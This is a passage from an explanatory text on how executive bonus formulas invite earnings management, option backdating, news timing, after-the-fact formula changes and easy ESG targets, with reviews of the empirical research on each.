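Healy tested the cap's effect better by comparing companies with capped bonus plans to companies with uncapped ones, matched on cash flow. Strong demand should affect both groups alike, but only companies with a cap have a reason to hide earnings above it. In nine of ten comparisons, accruals were lower where the cap was binding than where there was no cap. When capped companies were below their cap, their accruals were higher than those of uncapped companies, also in nine of ten comparisons, which fits the idea that they report the hidden earnings in other years. Both results were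 significant at about the 1% level or better.

This test also helps rule out the explanation that managers hold back earnings simply because they dislike volatility. Such a manager would hold some back in any very good year, but a bonus cap would give him no reason to hold back more. The comparison included only years above the threshold, though, so it could not resolve doubts about the evidence for baths.

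### Two challenges and a partial defence

*Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) repeated Healy's study with confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. Healy had used public formulas for the total amount a company could set aside for bonuses, which may differ from an individual executive's terms. Like Healy, Holthausen and colleagues found that managers move earnings downwards when their bonuses are at the maximum. They found no sign that managers do this when earnings are too low for any bonus, and they showed that Healy's method probably produced his finding that they do.

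Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995), in *Additional Evidence on Bonus Plans and Income Management*, found that when earnings before discretionary accruals fell below the threshold, managers tended to choose accruals that raised earnings, the opposite of a bath. They concluded that managers were smoothing earnings, or moving them between periods so that reported earnings vary less.

Their approach avoids Healy's sorting problem, but it can err in the other direction. To find a company's earnings before manipulation, researchers have to estimate the discretionary part of accruals and subtract it from reported earnings. Suppose a company with a threshold of 100 reports 102 without manipulating anything, and the estimate wrongly attributes 5 of that to the manager. The company then seems to have started at 97 and used accruals to get over the threshold. Healy had pointed out that any error in estimating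 discretionary accruals appears with the opposite sign in the estimate of earnings before manipulation. The smoothing result is therefore also less certain than it looks.

*Earnings-Based Bonus Plans and Earnings Management by Business-Unit Managers* (Guidry, Leone and Rock, 1999) avoided some of the confusion by studying business-unit managers within one large conglomerate. These managers have less reason than a chief executive to worry about the company's share price, so the bonus's effect on their accounting should be clearer. The results supported Healy's, including for managers below the bonus threshold. But because of that difference, their behaviour is a weak guide to what a chief executive does after a bad year.

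Koch and Wall (2000), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, offered a reason to expect such disagreement. In their model, managers choose accruals to maximize their own pay. They may smooth earnings, occasionally take a "big bath" by reporting a large loss at once, report as much income as they can now, or make earnings as variable as possible. Their choice can depend on the form of their pay and how much they value the future. If so, studies of companies with different pay plans could reach different results without any being wrong.

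### Bunching just above the goal

Another way to detect manipulation is to compare how many companies miss an earnings goal by a penny a share with how many beat it by a penny. If nobody is aiming at the goal, the two numbers should be about equal. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of what earnings would have been without manipulation.

Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, found that many more companies narrowly beat the goals in their executives' pay plans than narrowly missed them. A 2016 version of the paper covers 5,810 grants of bonuses, stock and options to chief executives at 974 large American companies. In that version, the imbalance appeared at both the target and the threshold, and it was clearest for earnings per share.

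A standard test found no sudden break in the distribution for sales or profit goals. A second method, which repeatedly drew random samples from the data and compared the averages, found an imbalance for all three kinds of goal. The second method deserves less weight because drawing more samples from the same data makes any difference look more certain.

Companies that just beat their earnings goals had higher accruals than those that just missed, after adjusting for the level normal for such companies, and their research spending grew less. Those that just beat profit goals spent less on sales and administration, a sign of real earnings management. These comparisons do not prove that the goals caused the behaviour, because boards choose the goals with managers' involvement, and some managers may narrowly beat a goal by working harder in the last weeks of the year.

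If a bonus depends on ranking above the median of a group of competitors, a manager does not know what result he needs until the competitors report, two or three months after the year ends. Bennett and colleagues found no bunching at such goals. We would expect this if bunching at other goals comes from managers steering towards a known number, but it would also be hard to aim extra effort at an unknown one.

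### What bunching can miss in a composite formula

Gopalan (2017), who co-wrote the study, recommended that boards use several measures, because performance clustered at the target more when a grant depended on only one. The test detected a break for single-measure grants (p = 0.01) but not for grants with multiple measures (p = 0.90). But only about 22% of the grants used multiple measures, and a break is harder to detect in a smaller sample. A separate regression found clustering around goals for both types of grant, with a larger estimate for those with multiple measures.

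Less bunching doesn't necessarily mean less manipulation. Suppose a chief executive has one target of $2.00 for earnings per share and another of $1,000 million for operating profit. He uses a few optimistic estimates to bring earnings to $2.01, and they also raise profit to $1,030 million. He has inflated profit, but a test for bunching just above the profit target wouldn't detect it because profit is now well past that target. Bennett and colleagues used this point to predict less bunching with several measures, since a manager can't easily beat all of them narrowly at once. Their result is therefore good evidence that some executives aim at single goals, but weak evidence that adding goals makes executives more honest.

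Results may also bunch at a bonus goal because managers are aiming for a nearby stock analysts' forecast. In *Earnings per share targets and CEO incentives*, Armstrong, Chau and colleagues (2025) compared bonus targets with analysts' forecasts of the same measure, using nearly 1,000 observations from 276 companies between 2006 and 2020. Most chief executives met the analysts' final forecast. They usually met the bonus target too if it was below that forecast, but were unlikely to meet it if it was higher.

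For instance, if analysts expect $2.00 a share and the bonus target is $1.95, a chief executive who meets the forecast also earns the full target bonus. If the target is $2.05, he may report $2.01 and accept a smaller bonus. The forecast matters to him because much of his pay depends on the share price, which tends to fall when a company misses its forecast. Healy's model omits this pressure because it assumes that managers care only about their bonuses.

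Armstrong and colleagues also found that nearly all the chief executives received some bonus for earnings per share, even when they missed the forecast. Those whose bonus target was easier to reach than the forecast tended to receive more pay for the year. That suggests some boards set easy targets to pay executives more. If so, a high success rate is weak evidence of either effort or accounting manipulation.

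### Why a manager smooths

Fear of dismissal can explain why some managers smooth earnings, making a bad year look better, when Healy's manager would make it look worse. In *A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1995) considered a manager who values keeping his job and whom the firm's owners may remove after poor results. They also assumed that the owners give recent results more weight than old ones when judging his prospects, which they called *information decay*.

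Suppose, for example, that the board averages the last two years' earnings, with double weight on the latest year, and dismisses the manager if the result is below 95. The company earns 120 in the first year and 80 in the second. The weighted average is about 93, and he loses his job. If he had moved 20 of earnings from the first year to the second, the company would have reported 100 in both years and he would have kept his job. With equal weights, the average would be 100 either way, so smoothing would not help him.

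If the bad year comes first, the manager has to borrow from next year's earnings. After an ordinary year of 100, earnings of 80 give a weighted average of 87. Moving 20 of next year's earnings into this year raises the average to 100, and he can hope that business recovers before he has to pay it back. Healy's bath would reduce this year's reported earnings to 65 and the average to 77. That might increase next year's bonus, but the manager would not be there to collect it.

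Bennett and colleagues found some support for this fear. Boards were about 1.5 percentage points more likely per year to force out a chief executive who missed a target, an increase that more than doubled the usual chance in their sample. The estimate accounts for the company's stock returns but rests on only 31 forced departures.

### Good years that raise the next target

A manager whose job is safe may still hold earnings back in a good year. Boards often base next year's target partly on this year's result, so a good year makes the next bonus harder to earn. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

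Suppose each extra dollar of earnings pays a manager 2 cents this year but permanently raises the target by 50 cents. His bonus is then 1 cent lower every year after that. After two years these losses cancel the gain, and if he expects to stay longer, he is better off without the extra dollar. A new chief executive would therefore have more reason to hold back earnings than one about to retire.

The ratchet effect can turn a target into an informal cap. In Healy's model, executives don't start saving earnings for later until earnings reach 150. If results above a target of, say, 125 raise next year's target steeply enough, they may start saving at 125. This could explain why results bunch at targets even when the bonus keeps rising beyond them. Jason Xiao, one of Armstrong's co-authors, explained in Binghamton University's *What's a CEO's incentive to go beyond their earnings per share goals?*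 (2026) that by outperforming too much, "you've raised the bar higher for the next year".

In Bennett and colleagues' data, better performance went with higher targets the following year. Companies that had just beaten their target were also 8.8% more likely to meet the next one than companies that had missed it or beaten it by a wide margin. Neither finding proves that boards base targets on past results. A growing economy would raise both this year's earnings and next year's target, even if the board ignored past results and looked only at forecasts.

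### What executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 78% said they would give up some of the company's economic value to make earnings smoother. Of the whole sample, 52% would accept only a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one.

The survey also asked executives what they would do if their company were about to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this reduced the company's value somewhat.

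The questions were hypothetical, so the answers do not show how often executives actually do this. But few people like to admit to harming their employer, so the true percentages are unlikely to be much lower. The answers also suggest that bonuses are only part of the explanation, because the executives attached more importance to their credibility with investors, the share price and their own reputations. Those reasons for smoothing would remain even if a board removed every threshold and cap from its bonus plan.

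### What survives the disagreement

The evidence for earnings shifting is strongest at the cap. Healy's matched comparison and the confidential data of Holthausen and colleagues both suggest that managers defer earnings that would add nothing to this year's bonus. In a good year, smoothing and the ratchet effect give them further reasons to defer. But the incentive does not prove that any given company acted on it. PPG, for example, still reported cash flow well above its cap in 2025.

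There is also good evidence that managers push earnings up when a goal is within reach, though it is often unclear whether they are trying to meet the board's goal or the analysts' forecast.

The weakest part of Healy's theory is its claim that managers take a bath, lowering earnings further, when earnings are already below the bonus threshold. The only study that supports this claim without using his sorting method covers business-unit managers, and a chief executive who takes a bath also risks losing his job. Managers still have an incentive to do it when a bonus is out of reach and they feel secure in their jobs.

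Changes in bonus plans may also have made baths less attractive near the threshold. In the formulas Healy studied, the bonus started from zero at the threshold and rose gradually. In most of the grants that Bennett and colleagues examined, pay jumps at the threshold. Suppose Healy's manager receives an extra $500,000 for reaching 100. With the same expectations as before, he now takes the bath only if earnings before his adjustments are below 87, instead of below 112, and otherwise pushes earnings up. With earnings of 90, he reports 105 instead of 75. In an early abstract, Bennett and colleagues reported more bunching at goals where pay jumps, but in the published abstract they emphasize a different feature, a payout that rises more slowly above the goal than below it.

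A composite formula can create such a jump even if the payout on every measure starts from zero. With PPG's 2025 cash flow and sales, an increase in adjusted earnings from $5.91 a share to the $5.92 required by the company's gate would have raised the score from zero to 58 points. The gate stops executives from collecting a bonus for cash flow while earnings collapse, but it also makes that one cent of earnings worth more than half the target payout.

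## How do executives time disclosures and influence their own formula?

Managers can change a reported performance measure by choosing favourable accruals. Executives can also raise their pay without changing the company's results. They can time news so that the share price is low or high on the day that matters for their pay, or persuade the board to change the formula once they know how the year is going.

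### Why the date of an award matters

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed *exercise price*, which companies usually set at the market price on the day they grant the option. An option therefore works like a formula with one measure, the share price, and a threshold that depends on the price on the grant day.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and news due tomorrow will lift them to $55. An executive who receives 100,000 options today can later buy shares at an exercise price of $50, instead of the $55 that would apply after the news, even though the company is worth the same either way. According to Buell (1999), the accounting researchers David Aboody and Ron Kasznik estimated that each dollar off the exercise price adds about 68 cents to an option's value. The gain is less than a dollar because the share price may later fall so far that the option is worthless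 at either exercise price. At that rate, receiving the options before the news is worth about $340,000 to the executive.

Awards of ordinary shares offer a smaller gain. If a board grants $1 million of stock at $50 a share, the executive receives 20,000 shares, which are worth $1.1 million after the news.

### Moving the award or moving the news

In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) examined 620 option awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after an award, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2% on average, and good earnings news tended to follow soon after the award. Yermack concluded that chief executives influenced when they received their options. In the 1996 working paper, he considered and rejected several other explanations, including that companies had changed the timing of the news rather than the awards.

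Aboody and Kasznik found evidence that some companies timed their news around option awards. They studied 2,039 awards at 572 companies that granted options on almost the same date every year, which left executives little room to move the award itself. In the 30 trading days after an award, the shares gained almost 2% more than expected. Companies were more likely to disclose bad news before the award date and tended to hold good news until after it. The average award was 65,000 options, so lowering the share price by a dollar on the award date was worth about $44,200 to the chief executive. Kasznik suggested that boards could weaken this incentive by granting options after the quarterly results.

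### Dates chosen with hindsight

Both studies assumed that the award date in a company's filings was the day the company made the award. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, questioned this. He studied 5,977 awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002, including 1,668 that did not follow a yearly schedule. After allowing for market movements, the shares lost about 3% in the 30 trading days before these unscheduled awards and gained almost 4% in the 30 days afterwards. The shares stopped falling and began rising right at the award date, and the pattern grew stronger over the years.

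Executives would have needed remarkable skill to predict these movements. Lie proposed that some companies had instead picked the grant date afterwards. Suppose that on June 30, with the shares at $60, a board decides to grant options. It looks back over the month, finds that the shares closed at $50 on June 8, and dates the award June 8. Each option starts with a built-in gain of $10. To an outsider, the award seems to have come just before a 20% rise.

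To test this idea, which became known as *backdating*, Lie split each company's returns into a part explained by market movements and a part specific to the company. He then compared each award date with five random dates at the same company. A chief executive may know that next week's earnings will please investors, but has no obvious way of knowing that the whole market is about to rise. Yet the part explained by the market was also unusually low just before unscheduled awards and unusually high just after them. Lie acknowledged that some insiders might be able to forecast the market, and that his test could not identify which companies had backdated.

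Backdating also weakens the earlier evidence on the timing of news. A company that backdates an award to a low point in its share price will often pick a day that follows bad news and precedes good news, even if nobody timed the news. The scheduled awards that Aboody and Kasznik studied could also have been backdated, because their definition allowed an award to fall up to a week either side of the previous year's date. When Lie allowed only a day's difference, the suspicious market movements around scheduled awards disappeared.

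Companies had reasons to backdate options instead of openly granting them at a discount. Accounting rules at the time required companies to record an expense if the exercise price was below the market price, and shareholders disliked discounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, came to treat failing to record this expense as fraud. In 2003 it alleged that the software company Peregrine Systems had understated its expenses by about $90 million in this way.

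### A reporting deadline as a test

Before August 29, 2002, executives could often wait until after the end of the financial year to report an option award. From that date, the SEC required them to report it within two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the change to separate backdating from foresight, because a chief executive who could predict good news could still do so under the new rule.

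The study compared 3,735 awards made after the change with awards from the preceding two and a half years. Under the old rule, the unusual fall in the share price in the week before an award was about six times as large as under the new rule, and the unusual rise in the week after was about five times as large. Under the new rule, awards reported within one day showed no unusual pattern. The pattern was strongest among the roughly one-fifth of awards that missed the deadline.

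Scandals such as Enron's collapse might have made executives more careful around the same time, but that would not explain why the pattern depended on how quickly they reported. The comparison between prompt and late reports is weaker evidence than the break in 2002, because honest companies may be the ones that report quickly.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, went on to estimate how common the practice was, using 39,888 awards at 7,774 companies from 1996 to 2005. Their method is simple. Without manipulation, a share should do worse in the 20 trading days after an award than in the 20 days before it about half of the time. If a fraction $p$ of awards are manipulated and always show a better return afterwards, the fraction $q$ that show a worse return is half of the rest, so

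$$q = 0.5\,(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad p = 1 - 2q$$

Across the whole sample, for example, returns were worse after the award than before it in 43.2% of cases, which implies that companies manipulated 13.6% of awards. The researchers estimated that 29.2% of companies had manipulated at least one award. Among unscheduled awards with an exercise price equal to the market price, the estimated share manipulated fell from 23.0% before the reporting rule to 10.0% after it. After the rule, the estimate was 7.0% for awards reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late.

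The method cannot distinguish backdating from granting options before good news or after a fall in the share price. But the estimate was only 0.3% for awards reported within a day, which a company could hardly have backdated, so backdating probably explains most of the pattern that earlier researchers attributed to foresight.

Executives still seem to time some awards and news. In a working paper, Sen measured returns from the day companies filed their award reports, by which time nobody could change the award date. Over the next 50 trading days, shares gained 1.79% more than predicted after unexpected awards, compared with 0.56% after expected ones. Backdating cannot explain a gain that starts after the filing, but a slow reaction by investors who read the award as a good sign could.

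Many companies responded to the backdating scandal by fixing their award dates in advance. This prevents backdating, but it also lets chief executives know in advance when a low share price will benefit them. *Right on Schedule* (2018) found unusual falls in share prices before these scheduled awards and rises after them. The pattern was related to how much chief executives stood to gain from a low price and how able they were to influence it.

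### Good news when shares vest

An executive who is about to sell wants a high price instead. Companies usually make executives wait several years before they can sell the shares they receive, and the end of that wait is called *vesting*. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto, Groen-Xu and Wang (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, found that American companies released about 20% more discretionary news (news whose timing the company can choose) in months when their chief executives' equity was due to vest.

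The increase came from positive news, and companies released less news in the months just before and after. Share prices rose temporarily, and chief executives sold shares soon after the releases.

Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so they probably did not choose them to match the news. There is also evidence against a more plausible explanation, that shares vest during a company's busy season. A company that grants shares every February may also launch its products every February, but a busy season should also bring more of the news that companies have to release on a fixed timetable, and that kind of news did not increase.

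This behaviour harms investors who buy at the temporary high, even though it doesn't affect the company's operations. It also makes paying in shares a less effective way for a board to avoid the problems of accounting measures, because the chief executive has some control over the share price on any given day.

### What American companies must disclose

Lawyers call an award made just before good news *spring-loaded*. Kodak made large grants to its executives the day before a major announcement in July 2020, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Tightens Accounting for Spring Loaded Equity Awards* (2021). In November 2021 the SEC's staff issued guidance on how companies should value such awards in their accounts. The guidance covers shares as well as options, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Issues Guidance on Spring Loaded Executive Compensation*.

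A separate rule, Item 402(x), requires companies to describe how they time option awards. They must also disclose options granted to top executives between four business days before and one business day after filing an annual report, a quarterly report or an announcement of material news (Troutman Pepper, 2024). For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the requirement began with their 2025 proxy statements. The rule does not require a company to adopt a timing policy (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Are Your Equity Grant Practices Ready for SEC Disclosure and Accounting Requirements*).

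The Advisors' Blog's *Disclosure Practices* (2025) reports that 14% of the 100 top companies surveyed by the law firm A&O Shearman disclosed an equity award close to the release of material news. These companies did not necessarily spring-load their awards, since a long-planned award date can fall near an earnings release by coincidence.

The disclosure window also does not cover some of the behaviour that researchers found. If a company announces a poor forecast on Monday and grants options on Wednesday, the award is outside the window, even though the executive benefits from the lower price. An award made two weeks before good news is also outside it.

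### Moving weight after the results are known

Executives can influence the formula itself as well as the news. Suppose a bonus gives equal weight to profit and customer satisfaction. Profit comes in at 120% of target and satisfaction at 80%. The board then decides that profit deserves more weight:

| Weights on profit and satisfaction | Points from profit | Points from satisfaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
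| 50% and 50% | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| 80% and 20% | 96 | 16 | 112% |

The score rises by 12 points with no change in performance. In general, moving a fraction $\delta$ of the weight from a measure with result $B$ to one with result $A$ changes the score by

$$\delta\,(A - B)$$

Changing the weights can raise a score only if the formula has more than one measure. The more the results on those measures differ, the more a change in weights can add. If PPG had swapped its weights on earnings and cash flow after seeing its 2025 results, its score would have risen from 97% to 140%.

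Executives can gain more from this kind of gaming when the formula has more measures. Suppose each measure comes in at 100% of target on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the results are independent and normally distributed. A chief executive who could put all the weight on the best measure after seeing the results would score about 111% on average with two measures, 117% with three and 123% with five. The real gains should be smaller, because actual measures tend to move together and boards rarely allow that much freedom.

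Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011) looked for evidence of this in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* One of their examples is Home Depot under Robert Nardelli, its chief executive in the early 2000s. The board had tied a long-term award to how the company's shareholder returns compared with those of similar companies. When the shares did badly, the board switched the measure to growth in earnings per share, which was strong.

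If powerful chief executives get their boards to do this more widely, their pay should depend more on whichever measure happened to do better. Morse and co-authors found this pattern in data on American companies, and estimated that such rigging accounted for at least 10% of the sensitivity of pay to performance. Companies where rigging was one standard deviation above average later lost 4.8% of their value.

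Wan (2013), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objected that almost all companies change their incentive contracts afterwards, including those with weaker chief executives. If every board moves ten points of weight to the better measure, a researcher who looks for the shift only among powerful chief executives will find it and wrongly attribute it to their power. Wan also argued that these changes can benefit shareholders.

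For instance, an oil company's board may base its chief executive's pay on the share price and on the safety and cost of operations. If the oil price collapses, the share price is a poor measure of the chief executive's work that year, and the board could sensibly rely more on the operating measures.

Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014) replied in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that a beneficial change of contract cannot explain why the companies then lost value. This is reasonable, but the loss does not prove that rigging caused it. A company heading for trouble may lose value while its board looks for other ways to keep its chief executive.

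Both sides accept that boards change contracts after the fact, and they disagree mainly about who benefits and why. A more direct test of the oil company's defence would be to see what its board does when the oil price soars. If the board then reduces the weight on the share price, it is removing luck from the formula. Reducing that weight only after the oil price falls would protect the chief executive from bad luck while letting him keep the gains from good luck.

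### Leaving costs out of earnings

A board can also redefine a measure without changing the weights. Many bonus formulas use *adjusted earnings*, which leave out costs that the board considers unusual or outside the executives' control. In *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*, Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2022) found that American companies whose adjusted earnings were far above their earnings under standard American accounting rules (GAAP) tended to pay their chief executives more than other factors would predict.

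An executive can gain more from a cost that the board excludes from the bonus formula than from an accrual, because accruals reverse, while an excluded cost may never reduce any bonus.

Defenders of adjustments argue that a bonus should reward what executives can control. If a flood costs a company 30 cents a share, cutting the chief executive's bonus for it gives no useful incentive. It only adds noise to pay, which makes the plan more expensive in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

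Some exclusions also prevent bad decisions. Suppose closing an old factory costs 30 cents a share this year and saves 10 cents in every later year. A chief executive who plans to retire in two years would lose out by closing it if the cost counted towards the bonus, so excluding the cost removes a reason to delay. But if the savings still count, the bonus reflects the benefits of a closure without its cost, and the executive might close a factory worth keeping or label ordinary expenses as part of the closure. A company that reports "unusual" restructuring costs every year is probably leaving out a normal cost of doing business.

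The size of an adjustment is therefore a poor guide to whether it is gaming. PPG paid 77% on that measure using adjusted earnings, and would have paid about 51% using official earnings. PPG had also set its target in adjusted earnings, so the resulting 13-point difference in the total score isn't necessarily a gain for the executives. They gain when the board excludes a cost that the target was supposed to cover, but not when the board had already left that cost out of the target. PPG's adjustment for its currency gain lowered the bonus, as we would expect if the board was trying to remove both good and bad luck.

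To check any of this, shareholders need to know the weights, the targets and the exclusions. Large American companies explain them in a section of the proxy statement called the Compensation Discussion and Analysis. In 2026 the SEC proposed letting a class of mostly smaller companies omit that section, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026).

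On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed broader changes in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). Most companies would report pay for two executives instead of five or more, and would have more freedom to judge which details are material. The current rules still apply to proxy statements in 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, companies that use the calendar year would first have to follow them in 2029.

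## Do more measures or stricter rules reduce manipulation in firms, or move it?

Boards can add measures to the pay formula, hoping that each will limit manipulation of the others. Boards and regulators can also crack down on one kind of manipulation, such as misstated accounts. Researchers have studied both approaches in real companies but have rarely measured whether the companies ended up better off, so it is hard to tell whether gaming fell or just moved.

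### Second bonuses at car dealerships

Some employers use extra measures to make up for the faults of the main one. For *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007), Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues sent five questionnaires to each of 1,203 car dealerships, for the owner, the general manager and the heads of the service, new-car and used-car departments. They received 1,057 replies, 18% of those sent, from 326 dealerships.

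The main bonus was usually a simple commission, such as 2% of gross profit. General managers who earned one averaged about $131,000 from it, compared with a salary of about $81,000. Depending on the job, 14% to 39% of managers could also earn a second bonus, and 4% to 19% a third. These extra bonuses were smaller and often covered something the main one missed. For example, unsold cars tie up the dealership's money, but this cost does not usually appear in a department's profit. A quarter of second bonuses depended on the number of cars sold or in stock, compared with 1% of main bonuses.

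The managers rated each measure from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much it encouraged cooperation with other departments and how much it tempted them to manipulate it. Gibbs and colleagues found that an extra measure's bonus was about $4,000 larger for each point by which it was rated better than the main measure at encouraging cooperation, and about $2,500 larger for each point by which it was rated less tempting to manipulate. The manipulation estimate has a standard error of about $1,600, so the true figure could easily be zero.

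Gibbs and colleagues measured the size of bonuses, not how much anyone manipulated. Bonus sizes show what the owners intended, but not whether managers manipulated less. In a 2004 version of the paper, Gibbs and colleagues wrote that dealerships use second and third bonuses partly to reduce incentives for manipulation, which is a reasonable reading of the owners' motives.

There is also reason to doubt that they did. A bonus for keeping fewer cars in stock makes inflating gross profit less rewarding only if the owner also cuts the commission on profit or the trick leaves more cars unsold. In the earlier worked example, gaming of the first measure fell because the designer moved half of the weight to a second measure. If dealership owners had done the same, managers with larger second bonuses should have had smaller main ones. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.07), although larger dealerships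 may pay more of both, which could hide such a tradeoff.

Owners seem to have used other penalties too. When a measure was easy to manipulate, managers were more likely to expect that missing its target would hurt their pay rises, promotion prospects or job security. This makes sense, because a poor result is an especially bad sign when the measure is easy to inflate.

### Complex contracts and later performance

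Chief executives' pay depends on many more measures than it used to. Albuquerque and colleagues' complexity score rose from an average of 2.98 in 2006 to 6.10 in 2019.

In comparisons of each company with itself over time, each extra point of contract complexity was associated with a return on assets about 0.09 percentage points lower the following year. At that rate, the whole increase in complexity since 2006 would correspond to a fall of about 0.3 percentage points in a return that averaged 5%. The relationship between complexity and later stock returns was weaker and often not statistically significant.

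The link between complexity and poor results was weaker when a contract's measures tended to move together. A chief executive can work on revenue and profit at once if they usually rise together, but has to sacrifice one goal for the other if the contract rewards both earnings per share and environmental investments that pay off years later. Albuquerque and colleagues estimated how closely measures move together from the goals that boards had set over the years, because the adjusted results are costly to collect.

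This finding implies a trade-off for a board that wants its measures to check each other. Measures that move together are easier to manage honestly, but a single trick can also raise all of them. A measure that falls when executives game another one is a better check, but it is also more likely to pull their honest work in different directions.

*Executive Compensation Complexity and Firm Performance* (2024), published in *Academy of Management Discoveries*, also found that companies with complex executive pay contracts performed worse on accounting, stock-market, and environmental and social measures. Chief executives who could think in more complex ways coped better with these contracts. The negative effect disappeared at companies that used only financial goals.

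Albuquerque and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between companies with a high share of nonfinancial measures and those with a low share. Both results could be right, because a company with a low share may still have a few nonfinancial goals. But the disagreement makes it hard to say whether boards should worry about the number of measures or the kind.

It is also unclear whether complexity caused the poor results. The abstract of the 2024 study describes an effect of complexity, but Albuquerque and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal. A board might add measures because the company has problems that will also lower its profits. The researchers consider this unlikely because the board would have to foresee poor results more than a year ahead. They also found similar results when they left the number of measures out of the complexity score.

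However, they also found that companies where no more than 80% of shareholder votes supported the executives' pay tended to have more complex contracts the next year. If early signs of trouble turn shareholders against the pay plan, the same trouble could lead to both a more complex contract and lower profits.

Even if complexity does harm performance, it might do so by distracting executives or giving them goals they can't reconcile, rather than by encouraging gaming. Lower profits don't necessarily indicate gaming either, because a company that stops inflating its earnings will report a lower return on assets for a while.

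### Targets that executives rarely miss

Many of the measures that boards have added concern the environment, employees or communities. Investors call these *ESG* (environmental, social and governance) measures. For fiscal 2022, Microsoft based 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board decided that he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid him 165% of the target for that part, or about $1.24 million.

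Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, read the 2023 proxy statements of the S&P 500 companies and found that 315 of the 500 used ESG targets in executive pay, nearly always in the annual bonus. Companies met or exceeded all of their ESG targets in 188 of the 247 cases with enough information, or 76%. For financial targets in annual bonuses, the figure was 212 of 479, or 44%. Only 2% of companies missed every ESG target, while 22% missed every financial one.

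A target that executives almost always meet works like a small addition to salary, and it matters most in bad years. Suppose a company's financial measures would pay 60% of the target bonus. If the board moves 15% of the weight, the average in the study, to an ESG measure that pays 120%, the bonus rises to 69% of target.

The high success rate could also mean that companies set demanding goals and worked hard to meet them. Badawi and Bartlett tested this by checking whether companies that met all their ESG targets had better ESG ratings from three agencies, either before or afterwards. They found no relationship, but these companies did face more shareholder votes against their executives' pay. Badawi and Bartlett concluded that companies probably set easy targets, although they accept that the ratings may be poor measures.

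Missed targets are a better clue. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one, over a third missed a worker safety goal, usually based on the injury rate they report to the government. Outsiders can check this number, and a company can't easily redefine it. It is much easier to declare success on a vague goal, such as maintaining a "focus on diversity and inclusion". WTW's *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025), a consulting firm's comparison of payouts, similarly found that qualitative ESG measures in annual bonuses tended to pay more than quantitative ones.

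But non-ESG targets can be generous too. About 70% of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed results for long-term awards without ESG goals paid more than the target amount. WTW also found that ESG and financial measures paid out at broadly similar rates, except in North American annual bonuses, where ESG measures paid notably more.

In a 2025 presentation, Badawi and Bartlett added preliminary results for 1,719 smaller companies, which they had coded using ChatGPT. Only about 24% of these companies used ESG targets, and their executives met them less often than executives at the large companies did. Companies in financial distress were more likely to use ESG targets but less likely to pay out on them. Badawi and Bartlett called this tentative evidence against *greenwashing*, the theory that companies use the targets to look responsible without changing anything. A struggling company that wanted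 to pad its executives' pay would presumably pay out more often.

### Critics and real effects

Even a demanding ESG target can misdirect effort. Bebchuk and Tallarita's *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022) criticized ESG pay because its measures are narrow and outsiders cannot check most of its goals. They studied the 97 American companies in the S&P 100, and 52.6% of these companies used ESG measures in their chief executive's 2020 pay, according to Conversable Economist's *Qualms about Linking Executive Pay to Social Goals* (2023).

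The argument about narrow measures is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem again. If a bonus rewards a lower injury rate, executives have less reason to spend on wages or training, which also matter to workers. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review of climate goals in pay, describes Bebchuk and Tallarita's further warning that executives with two sets of goals can avoid accountability for either. A chief executive can blame low profits on environmental spending and slow environmental progress on the need for profit.

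The best evidence for real effects comes from data other than the bonus figures. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues, 2023) covers nearly 4,400 companies in 21 countries. According to a summary by IESE, the business school where two of the researchers work, companies that linked pay to ESG goals later reduced their carbon emissions but did not gain financially in the short term. The share of companies with such pay rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021.

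Emissions are a better test than payouts because they are closer to what the board says it wants. But the link between ESG pay and lower emissions may not be causal. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues suggest that companies adopt ESG pay partly to make existing pledges more credible, and a company that has already pledged to cut emissions may do so however it pays its executives. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a coal plant that keeps running under a new owner. That would be redirection too, even though the company's figures would improve.

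ESG targets may also affect how hard executives work to improve financial results. According to an article in ProMarket, pay becomes less sensitive to financial performance when companies add ESG measures, but profit and stock returns do not change in the near term. Weaker financial incentives should reduce both honest effort to raise earnings and the temptation to inflate them, so the unchanged profits do not show whether executives manipulated less.

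### When regulators police the accounts

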